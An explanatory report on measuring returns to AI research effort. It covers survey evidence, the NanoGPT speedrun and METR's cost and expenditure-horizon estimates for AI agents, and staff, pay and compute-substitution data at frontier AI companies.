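Grace and colleagues suspected that some people had misread the question, because unexpectedly many answered 0% or 100%. A respondent who thought that an input made no difference might, for example, have answered 100%, meaning that all the progress would still have happened. Such mistakes would make the inputs look more alike. If the true average answers were 70% for one input and 30% for another, and a fifth of respondents reversed the scale, the measured averages would be 62% and 38%. This possibility weakens Grace and colleagues' argument that the fairly even answers are evidence against cheap computing being the main cause of progress.

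Respondents may also have had limited knowledge of the decade in question, since the median respondent had worked in their main area of AI for five years. They put researcher effort near the bottom, even though researchers might be expected to exaggerate the importance of their own work. But the problems with the question make this weak evidence about how much researchers contributed.

### Progress attracts researchers

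It is hard to tell from any of these comparisons whether effort caused progress, because progress also attracts effort. The computer vision series starts in 2012, the year of AlexNet, whose success is probably one reason so many people began publishing on deep learning. In an extreme case, efficiency might have doubled every nine months regardless of how many people joined the field, while the number of authors doubled every 13 months in response. The ratio of growth rates would still be 1.45, even though the extra researchers had no effect.

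Detailed data reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose a promising new idea in chess leads developers to propose and test many variations. The idea causes both the extra tests and the faster progress, so the estimate of λ is too high. But if developers run more tests when they are stuck, heavy testing will coincide with slow progress and the estimate will be too low.

The solution, as in the study of wartime production, is to find what economists call an instrument, something that changes effort for a reason unrelated to progress. For chess, this could be a power failure that took some of the testing computers offline for a month. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but did not find a convincing one with enough data.

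Douglas and Verstyuk also recognize that managers who see a technology becoming more productive may hire more people to work on it, so a simple regression of output on staff gives misleading exponents. Taking α from payroll data avoids this bias, but the resulting exponent of 0.8 reflects how research companies divide their income, not what happened when AI gained or lost researchers. If a laboratory spent 80% of its budget on computing and 20% on staff, the same method would give researchers an exponent of 0.2.

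### Short series with similar trends

Even long series can contain little information about the effect of researchers if effort and efficiency rise together. This is the statistical side of Sahal's result that steady trends cannot separate effort from time. As a rule of thumb, if the logarithms of the two series have a correlation of ρ, then n observations are only as useful for estimating λ and β separately as

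n · (1 − ρ²)

observations would be if the series were uncorrelated. Erdil and colleagues applied this to Bloom and colleagues' data on researchers and productivity in the American economy from 1948 to 2014. The correlation was 0.974, so 67 yearly figures were worth about 67 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3.

When they fitted the production function to these data, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect (p = 0.13). They estimated a return of about 0.25, not far from Bloom and colleagues' 0.32, but both estimates are meaningful only if we already believe that researchers affect productivity. The AI series are even shorter. Douglas and Verstyuk had between 9 and 26 observations for each measure of output.

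### Errors in counting effort

Changes in the average quality of researchers distort the return most in fields that grow slowly. The number of SAT authors rose by about 9% a year. If their average quality fell by 2% a year, quality-adjusted effort grew by only about 6.5%, and the ratio of growth rates rises from 4.2 to 5.5. In computer vision, where the number of authors rose by almost 90% a year, the same fall changes the ratio only from 1.45 to 1.50.

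Fast-growing fields pose a different problem, which is deciding whom to include. Many people who began publishing on deep learning for computer vision had presumably worked on computer vision already. If we count only their deep-learning work, effort starts near zero and grows very quickly, whereas if we count everyone in computer vision, effort grows more slowly and the return is higher. If effort grew half as fast under the broader definition, the ratio would be 2.9. Erdil and colleagues would ideally choose the definition that best predicts progress, but they found that often no measure of effort predicts it significantly better than assuming effort has no effect.

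Random errors in yearly effort figures usually make effort look less important than it is. In a simple regression, the estimated effect is roughly the true effect multiplied by the share of the variation in measured effort that is real. If a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of measured effort is noise, a true λ of 0.8 will appear to be about 0.6. The production function also includes efficiency, so the errors can bias the estimate of β too, which makes the direction of the bias in the ratio of the two harder to predict.

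The author counts also leave out experimental compute, although Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates. If experimental compute in computer vision grew as fast as the number of authors, and the two inputs contributed equally, the central return of 1.4 would apply to doubling both. Doubling only the researchers would then have a return of about 0.7.

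## The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Every record has a date, a named contributor and published code, so researchers can match effort to progress much more closely than they could by counting all the authors in a field.

The contest began after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. In May 2024 his program took 45 minutes on eight H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres, to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. At that loss, the model gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of about 1 in 27 (e^3.28 ≈ 27).

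*modded-nanogpt* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) requires contestants to reach the same loss on the same chips without changing the stream of text. They can change almost anything else, including the network's design and the optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each training step. Because the loss varies from run to run, they normally have to submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target (p < 0.01). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 82 records by April 2026, which together cut training time by a factor of 33, to about 82 seconds.

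Faster chips can't explain any of this gain, and measuring it doesn't require estimating how much compute a benchmark score is worth. Compute for experiments also matters less than in most AI research. One prolific contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That contributor and another prolific one, who set 25 records between them, said they had each spent about $3,000–4,000 on computing for all their records.

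Training time is still not quite the same as algorithmic efficiency, since some records come from making the chips do the same arithmetic faster. The timings also have small inconsistencies. A rule change after record 21 added about four seconds, and records 23 and 24 later turned out to miss the target by about 0.001. Jordan kept them because he thought one of his own changes had caused the miss.

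### From idea to record

The contest's best-known invention is Muon, an optimizer that makes each update to a matrix of parameters act about equally strongly in all directions. Jeremy Bernstein sent Jordan's group a draft paper that suggested a fast way to approximate this operation. The group tried several versions and drew on what it had learned in an earlier contest on small images. Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024, and later records included further improvements to the optimizer.

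Work on record 34, from September 2025, began with about 20 hours of looking at the test text and the model's attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that let each piece of text draw on earlier ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* explains that several heads often attend only to the previous piece, which wastes attention. The contributor therefore added a small module that mixes about 7% of the previous piece's representation into the current one. After three to five hours of tuning, training time fell by 1.1 seconds, or 0.7%.

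By 2026, even small gains could require many failed attempts. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen changes, most of which made training slower or less accurate. One idea, from a published paper, was to subtract the part of an attention layer's output that repeats information the model already has about the current token. Subtracting all of it in three layers missed the target loss. The students then let the model learn how much to subtract in each head and extended the change to six layers. The final version, about 15 lines of code, lowered the loss enough to end training 30 steps earlier, which cut the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds.

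### Depth and origin of the ideas

In April 2026 METR classified the first 77 records, which came from 36 contributors and together made training 31 times as fast. A researcher reviewed each code change with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and rated the depth of the idea behind it. A shallow change might adjust a setting or adopt a new software library. A moderate change adapts a method in a way that takes expertise, and a deep change involves a novel idea or an unexpected use of an old one. The top rating, breakthrough, is for new research that others widely adopt, such as Muon.

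Shallow and moderate changes accounted for about 21x of the 31x speedup, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. Record 12, for example, mostly involved switching to a newly released attention library, yet it cut training time by 30%, more than Muon did.

METR also classified ideas by origin. Ideas imported directly from elsewhere produced a 6.7x speedup, adapted ideas 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6x. On a logarithmic scale, these are about 55%, 32% and 14% of the total speedup. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records used inventions. One of these inventions, a deep change described in ClassicLarry's *New Record* (2026), gave the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens and saved 5.1 seconds.

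These shares count only time saved in the contest. Developers later used Muon to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and the 1.6x does not include any of that benefit.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person: record 32 (Hiverge), record 60 (Locus), record 69 (Aster) and record 72 (Station). METR rated the changes in these records shallow or moderate and classed all of them as imported or adapted. Station also found that the compiled code was ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, especially since many recent human records look similar. It is also unknown how much people directed these agents, how much compute the agents used, or how often they failed.

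### The cost of a 1% improvement

In *Expenditure Horizon*, a study from July 2026, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. This is about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour ($2,400, rounded up). The wage corresponds to $300,000 a year, which METR considered a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher.

The two contributors estimated how long they had spent on six of their records. The last column divides the hours by the percentage improvement.

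| Record | Improvement | Hours | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

These hours include a lot of time spent on ideas that failed. For record 58, a new attention design, the contributor tried about 30 ideas over roughly three days of a Christmas break.

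To cover all the records, METR had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each code change and its discussion and estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed. The model's estimates averaged 13 hours per record, or 10 hours per 1%. For the six records above, the model's total was 37% lower than the contributors' own, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%.

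The corrected figure was therefore bound to be fairly close to the interview figure of 14 hours, so their agreement adds little evidence. The 95% interval for the correction factor is 1.07 to 2.62, which implies a cost of about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. This interval accounts for the small number of records but not for errors in the contributors' memories.

With the correction, all 82 records took about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000. About $50,000 of this went into the records up to number 19, in January 2025, when a 1% improvement cost around $200. The later records cut training time by 57%, equivalent to about 83 successive cuts of 1% (0.99^83 ≈ 0.43). Dividing the remaining $200,000 by 83 gives about $2,400 per 1% cut.

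METR found no clear rise in the cost after record 19. If λ is 1, this implies a β of about 0. The estimate for Stockfish was 0.476. METR was surprised by the result and doubted that it would hold over a wider range. If we include the early records, efficiency was typically about 5.7 times as high in the later period and a 1% gain cost 12.5 times as much, so

β ≈ ln 12.5 / ln 5.7 ≈ 1.45

This is probably too high, because the early costs leave out the work of the people who developed the borrowed techniques.

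The effort needed for a given improvement may also look flat after record 19 because of the method. The language model's estimates of hours had essentially no correlation with the size of an improvement or its place in the sequence, though METR points out that they varied from record to record by about 8 hours either way. Random guesses averaging 13 hours would also make that effort look steady, as long as the average improvement per record stayed the same. METR calls the evidence for a stable relationship very weak, although both contributors said that finding improvements took them about as long as before.

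### Conversion to QARYs

A salary of $300,000 at $150 an hour implies a working year of 2,000 hours, which matches the Center for AI Safety's definition of a QARY. If the contributors were researchers of standard quality, a 1% improvement took 16 hours, or 16 / 2,000 = 0.008 QARYs, and the whole contest took about 0.8 QARYs. Halving the training time requires about 69 successive cuts of 1%, or 0.55 QARYs.

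| Assumption | Cost per 1% | QARYs per 1% | QARYs to halve training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at $150 | $2,400 | 0.008 | 0.55 |
| 8 hours at $150 | $1,200 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| 32 hours at $150 | $4,800 | 0.016 | 1.1 |
| 16 hours at $75 | $1,200 | 0.008 | 0.55 |
| 16 hours at $300 | $4,800 | 0.008 | 0.55 |

The wage doesn't affect the QARYs in this table because METR estimated hours first and then converted them to dollars. Calculating hours from the $2,500 instead would give about 8 hours at $300 an hour or 33 at $75, rather than 16. If hours are weighted by pay, a higher wage raises the estimate. For example, if the contributors could earn $300 an hour and a standard researcher earns $150, each of their hours counts double, and a 1% improvement takes 0.016 QARYs.

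It is unclear what quality weight the contributors should get. One contributor, who wrote *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, was responsible for most of that 20% but did not work in AI and had studied language models for only six months, in their free time. With the Center for AI Safety's weight of 0.1 for engineers, 16 hours would be 0.0008 QARYs. The uncertainty in the weight is larger than a factor-of-two error in the hours.

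### Unrecorded and borrowed effort

METR's total counts only work that led to a record, and METR says it probably underestimates the human effort. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025. If many people were trying and failing during those months, the estimate omits their work. METR considers it reassuring that ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speedup, since this suggests there isn't a large hidden group of contestants, but that figure covers only people who set records.

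Some failures are public. In *modded nanogpt value embeddings*, snimu (2025) published many unsuccessful experiments along with a faster time on a separate track for a larger model. At METR's rate, the Yale students' 0.7% improvement would have taken about 12 hours, which seems too low for three people and dozens of failed experiments.

The total for the contest also excludes time spent thinking. According to METR's interview notes, one contributor spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and chatting about ideas, although METR describes this as several days in its main text. Spread over that person's 18 records, the 500 hours add about 28 hours to each. Including them would by itself raise the contest total by 30%.

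Borrowed ideas also make progress appear to take less effort than it did. In METR's data, a 1% improvement took about two hours with a borrowed idea and roughly 16 hours with an original one. Record 25 saved about four seconds by upgrading PyTorch, a standard AI software library. At the rate for original ideas, an improvement of that size would have taken nearly 40 hours, but PyTorch's developers did most of the work behind it.

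Leaving out this earlier work can change the estimated return to research effort. Between record 19 and record 82, accumulated effort rose from about 330 to 1,650 hours, while efficiency rose 2.3-fold. The return to accumulated effort is then

ln 2.3 / ln(1,650/330) ≈ 0.5

If contestants also relied on 1,000 hours of outside research done before record 19, the totals become 1,330 and 2,650 hours, and the return rises to about 1.2. They surely relied on far more than 1,000 hours, but much of that research also benefited other projects, and there is no obvious way to decide what share to count toward the speedrun.

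### Larger models

Some of the gains have carried over to somewhat larger models. When Jordan and colleagues adapted the speedrun code to a model with 350 million parameters in January 2025, training time fell from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup, compared with 15-fold for the small model at that point. They also scaled up an October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold reduction in cost. The small model's speedup was then about 3.5-fold, though that figure measures training time rather than cost.

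Neither test shows which changes carried over. Jordan and colleagues think some of them probably won't work at large scale, and METR warns that training a model with more than 100 billion parameters may be very different. Experiments on the Transformer suggest that some gains can also grow with scale. If only half of the later gains carried over, a 1% improvement in a large model would take 32 hours of speedrun work instead of 16, plus the work of finding out which half was useful.

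### The expenditure horizon

METR needed an estimate of human costs so that it could compare people with AI agents. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below this budget the agent is more cost-effective, and above it people are. If s_A(x) is the agent's improvement after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the human improvement, METR's formal definition is

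horizon = sup { x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) }

or the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then nothing else. If people need $2,500 for the same improvement, the horizon is $2,500. If the agent is better at every budget, there is no finite horizon, and if the two curves have similar slopes, a small error can move the horizon a long way.

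*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) had asked agents to reproduce known records. METR wanted new improvements, so it started six models from record 78, set in March 2026, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. None of the models seemed to know about later records, but in previous runs from record 12, some had recalled improvements that people made after that record.

When METR repeated the measurements, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons were about $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, whereas $10,000 of human labour should make it about 4% faster. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected others as brittle, such as stopping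 training as soon as the loss first reached the target.

| Human cost per 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest assumed cost, GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. The comparison includes the cost of the agents' experiments, which made up about 70–90% of their total costs, but leaves out the human contributors' much smaller computing costs. METR thinks its setup wasted a lot of computing, but that fixing this wouldn't change the horizons dramatically, because the agents were finding few further improvements by the end.

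The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that the study left out models released after Opus 4.8, including Opus 5, which might waste less effort on dead ends. It adds that people usually work with AI tools, while METR tested agents working alone. METR acknowledges this and says an experiment comparing people with and without AI help would be very informative but hard to organise.

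Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports better results with much more computing. Its two agents worked on a track where contestants minimise training steps and can change little except the optimizer. They did about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours of chip time, and one reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. But staff intervened about 100 times, and the agents built heavily on methods that human contestants had just published. When Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas, they failed to improve on the baseline.

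## Staff, pay and compute at frontier AI companies

METR could estimate the hours behind each speedrun record because the contestants publish their code. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, publish nothing comparable, so outsiders have to infer their research effort from staff counts and spending. Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate a return to research effort of about 1. The estimate depends on how they combine people with compute, because these companies spend more of their research money on compute than on researchers.

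### Total staff

Staff across frontier AI companies grew around 2–3x a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI data cited by Cunningham and colleagues. They also cite *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which estimated similar rates for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. The Information reported broadly similar growth in 2023, from 85 to 300 employees at Anthropic and from 375 to 770 at OpenAI. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a LessWrong post, also found that staff at least doubled every year at some companies.

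In October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). This is 62 times as many as at the start of 2023, so its staff grew about 3x a year for almost four years.

We can estimate Anthropic's staff growth in the latest year from its revenue. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that yearly revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. According to Anthropic's other published figures, its revenue for the twelve months to September 2025 was roughly $2.6–2.9 billion. At $1.4 million per employee, that implies about 1,900 to 2,100 employees at that point. Its headcount has since grown by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8.

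These are counts of all employees. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database, the source of the 2–3x figure, is meant to count full-time, permanent staff and exclude part-time data contractors, but companies don't all report on the same basis. OpenAI's total includes many people in support roles whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Companies also outsource different amounts of work. Epoch AI warns in its work on revenue per employee that published counts may be months old. At 2.5x a year, staff grow by 26% in three months, so a three-month-old count is about 20% too low.

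A company's total staff can also grow faster than its research staff. In a study of job postings, Epoch AI found that the increase in hiring was concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. Suppose a company grows from 1,000 people to 2,500 in a year while researchers fall from 60% of its staff to 40%. The number of researchers rises from 600 to 1,000, so research staff grows 1.7x while total staff grows 2.5x. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the implied return to research effort is 2.2 using researchers and 1.2 using total staff. Whitfill and Wu had only total staff counts, so they assumed that the ratio of research staff to other staff stayed constant.

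Even a perfect count of researchers would not measure QARYs, because it leaves out quality. Whitfill and Wu treat all employees as equally productive. Their pay data would be a poor basis for weighting employees by quality, because much of it comes from job postings and salary websites, and they had to assume that salary made up 40% of total compensation.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be growing faster than the AI industry as a whole, just as Intel's early growth may have outpaced the chip industry's. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic still had far fewer staff than Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. If, for example, a company of 1,000 people grows to 2.5 times its size while one of 6,000 grows by 10%, their combined staff grows by only 30%.

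### Weighting inputs by spending

Cunningham and colleagues measure research effort R by combining researchers L, experimental compute E, and the inference compute K that runs AI systems doing research. Its growth rate is

g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

where each S is an input's share of research spending and each g is that input's growth rate.

The formula assumes that a 1% increase in every input raises effort by 1%. This is only a choice of scale, because the exponent λ in the research production function allows for diminishing returns to effort. The formula also assumes that companies get as much research as they can for their money. The last dollar spent on staff must then add as much effort as the last dollar spent on compute, or the company could get more effort by moving money from one to the other.

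Consider a company that spends a third of its $100 million research budget on staff. A 1% increase in all its inputs would cost $1 million and raise effort by 1%. About $333,000 of that would go to staff, and since each extra dollar adds the same amount of effort, the extra staff would account for a third of the gain. Increasing staff alone by 1% therefore raises effort by about 0.33%. In general, the elasticity of effort with respect to an input equals that input's share of spending:

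(∂R/∂X) · (X/R) = (price of X · X) / total spending

Multiplying each elasticity by the growth of its input and adding the results gives the formula for g_R.

The second assumption is doubtful when chips are scarce. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). If a company wants more chips at the going price but can't get them, an extra dollar of compute would add more research than an extra dollar of pay, so compute's share of spending understates its importance. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even when a company doesn't minimise its costs, the shares reflect what it believes each input is worth. That holds if the company misjudges its needs, but not if it can't buy all the compute it wants.

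An analyst can also start from total spending. Spending is price times quantity, so

g_R = g_spending − g_prices

where g_prices is the average growth in the prices of the inputs, weighted by spending. With complete data the two methods give the same answer. They differ in what an analyst has to know, which is the quantity of each input in one case and its price in the other.

To see why prices matter, suppose a company's staff grows 2.5x and pay rises 20%, so spending on staff triples. Its compute grows 4x while the price per unit falls 30%, so spending on compute grows 2.8x. Staff spending is a third of the budget, and algorithms improve 3x.

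| Measure of effort | Growth in a year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 2.5x | 1.20 |
| Total spending divided by pay | 2.4x | 1.26 |
| Total spending, uncorrected | 2.9x | 1.04 |
| Total spending corrected for all prices | 3.4x | 0.89 |
| Average growth of inputs, weighted by spending | 3.4x | 0.89 |

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending by a wage. This works badly for frontier AI companies because it treats compute as if its price rose with pay, when the price fell. Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index suits AI research, because compute prices fall quickly and wages do not.

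### The share spent on people

The main evidence on how much AI companies spend on staff relative to compute is a 2024 estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of it, about a third of the cost of training models goes to researchers' salaries. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up 59–75% of research spending, which leaves 25–41% for people.

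Most research compute seems to go to experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and the other 90% went to training that did not directly affect the models it released. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 model family. These figures are shares of compute rather than of all research spending, so they do not give S_E directly.

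Anthropic's prospectus is more informative about compute than about staff. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and Tom's Hardware estimated those for free access and research.

| Anthropic's spending on compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8x |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3x |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | 5.4x |
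| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9x |

The company's total compute bill therefore understates how fast its research compute grew. The 4.9x figure is uncertain because it compares two lower bounds, and the category includes final training runs and employees' everyday use of Claude. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute between training and research. It also uses four kinds of chip without disclosing the proportions, so outsiders cannot easily convert its spending into an amount of compute.

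Other figures suggest that spending growth has sped up. Anthropic's compute bill tripled in 2025, to $7.33 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The bill for the second quarter of 2026 was four times as high as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026) puts the longer-term trend at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI.

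The accounts also set a loose upper limit on the labour share. In 2025 Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion, of which $5.32 billion did not go to compute. Suppose that half of its compute was for research, as in the first half of that year, and that the entire $5.32 billion was researchers' pay. Labour's share of research spending would then be

5.32 / (5.32 + 3.67) ≈ 59%

The real share must be well below this, since the $5.32 billion also covered sales, administration and every other cost. The accounts are consistent with a share of one third, but also with one fifth.

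### The return with and without compute

With algorithms improving 3x a year, the return using headcount alone is about 1.6 if staff doubles each year and 1.0 if it triples. Now let labour be one third of spending, and let compute grow 4x a year. The 4x is illustrative, though close to the recent growth in Anthropic's spending. With staff doubling, effort grows at

g_R = (1/3) · ln 2 + (2/3) · ln 4 ≈ 1.16

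and the return falls to ln 3 / 1.16 ≈ 0.95. With staff tripling it is about 0.85.

The next table repeats the calculation with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1x a year and Ho's best guess of 10x.

| Algorithmic progress | Staff only, doubling | Staff only, tripling | With compute, staff doubling | With compute, staff tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1x a year | 1.07 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
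| 3x a year | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 10x a year | 3.32 | 2.10 | 1.99 | 1.78 |

Moving from 2.1x to 10x triples the return in every column. Including compute lowers the return by 15–40%, which is enough to move it from above 1 to below 1 for the 3x estimate.

The exact labour share makes little difference to the return. If staff grows 2.5x and algorithms improve 3x, the return is 0.92 with labour at 41% of spending and 0.87 with labour at 25%. The share matters only to the extent that staff and compute grow at different rates. In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute both triple each year, so effort also triples whatever the labour share, and the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

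They left inference compute out of that calculation because they had no data on its share and assumed it was small. Leaving it out will be harder to defend in future. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If an input's quantity grows 100-fold while its share of research spending rises from 0.1% to 10%, it adds 0.5% to effort when weighted by its starting share and 58% when weighted by its final share. A simple weighted average therefore needs frequent data when shares change this fast.

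The calibration also combines a 3x estimate of algorithmic progress, based on models released between 2012 and 2023, with staff figures that begin in 2022. If research effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, the return in that period was above 1. If algorithmic progress has since sped up, as Ho thinks possible, the return in recent years was also higher.

Ho and Whitfill did a similar calculation for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew at 1.3 a year in logarithms (3.7x) and staff at 0.85 (2.3x), with two thirds of the weight on compute. They put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at 1.1 (3x), so the return is

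1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate closely matches the others, but it uses much the same evidence, so the agreement provides little additional support. If compute prices fell, the amount of compute grew faster than spending on it.

Both calculations leave out research done elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill think the true return could be higher, because academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. For example, suppose companies supply half of the useful research and their effort grows 3.2x in a year, while the other half grows 1.2x. Total effort then grows 2.2x, and the return is 1.4 instead of 0.95. However, academic ideas may be less useful to frontier companies, because nobody knows whether they work in very large models until someone tests them there.

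### Whether compute can replace researchers

Spending shares show what happens when a company adds a few per cent more staff or compute. Large changes also depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can take the place of the other. Whitfill and Wu use a standard equation for this:

R = [γ · E^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so researchers might make up for a lack of compute by designing experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller scale. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and hiring more people without buying more compute eventually adds almost nothing. At σ = 1 the equation becomes the Cobb-Douglas function.

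The table below shows how much research effort increases when staff grows and compute does not, starting from a labour share of one third.

| Staff multiplied by | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30x | 1.26x | 1.20x | 1x |
| 10 | 3.2x | 2.2x | 1.4x | 1x |
| 100 | 20x | 4.6x | 1.5x | 1x |

Unless σ is close to zero, it hardly matters for a single doubling. Over a hundredfold increase it makes an enormous difference.

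Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute leads it to use σ% more compute per employee. They could therefore estimate σ from

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where w is pay and r is the price of compute.

With compute measured in the ordinary way, the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes. When compute was replaced with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its leading models (research compute divided by training compute), the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments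 are needed in fixed proportions.

An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose that over some period pay rises by 50%, the price of compute halves, and companies use ten times as much compute per employee. Compute has become three times cheaper relative to pay, and its use per employee has risen tenfold, so

σ = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1

But if the leading models also become ten times larger, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much as before, or 3.3 times as much relative to pay. Companies in this example still run the same number of full-scale experiments per employee, which implies that researchers' work cannot substitute for those experiments (σ = 0).

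It is hard to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu think the data are better for the model that uses ordinary compute. But they also point out that if that model were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change σ, and it changed σ from 2.58 to about zero. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives independent support for the importance of large experiments. It quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The speedrun contributor who found ideas scarcer than compute was working on a very small model.

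The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of full-scale experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that it could make their experiment-based estimate badly wrong. An estimate by You for OpenAI in 2024 implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, although the two sources may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but there is no evidence that it was.

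Whitfill and Wu's finding that compute and researchers are strong substitutes depends on how they measure compute prices. When they calculated these prices differently, their estimate of σ for ordinary compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. This is slightly on the complements side and statistically consistent with σ = 1. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every robustness check, but this is true only of most of them, including one restricted to DeepMind, which has the best pay data.

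In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a milder form of complementarity (ρ = −0.2, or σ ≈ 0.83), under which an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. In the comments on the post, he accepted an argument that complementarity is probably weaker than this, because the ratio of researchers to compute has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. He thought the argument was less persuasive if the relevant input is large experiments instead of ordinary compute.

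Ho and Whitfill conclude that further analysis of existing data won't settle such questions and call for experiments. A company could, for example, give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they improve algorithms. Successful researchers tend to get more compute, and random assignment would remove this bias. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing ideas at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) left bottlenecks in experimental compute out of its model.

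If compute is a good substitute for researchers, extra QARYs are always useful. But a QARY count includes only people, so it would then miss a growing part of research effort as compute gets cheaper.

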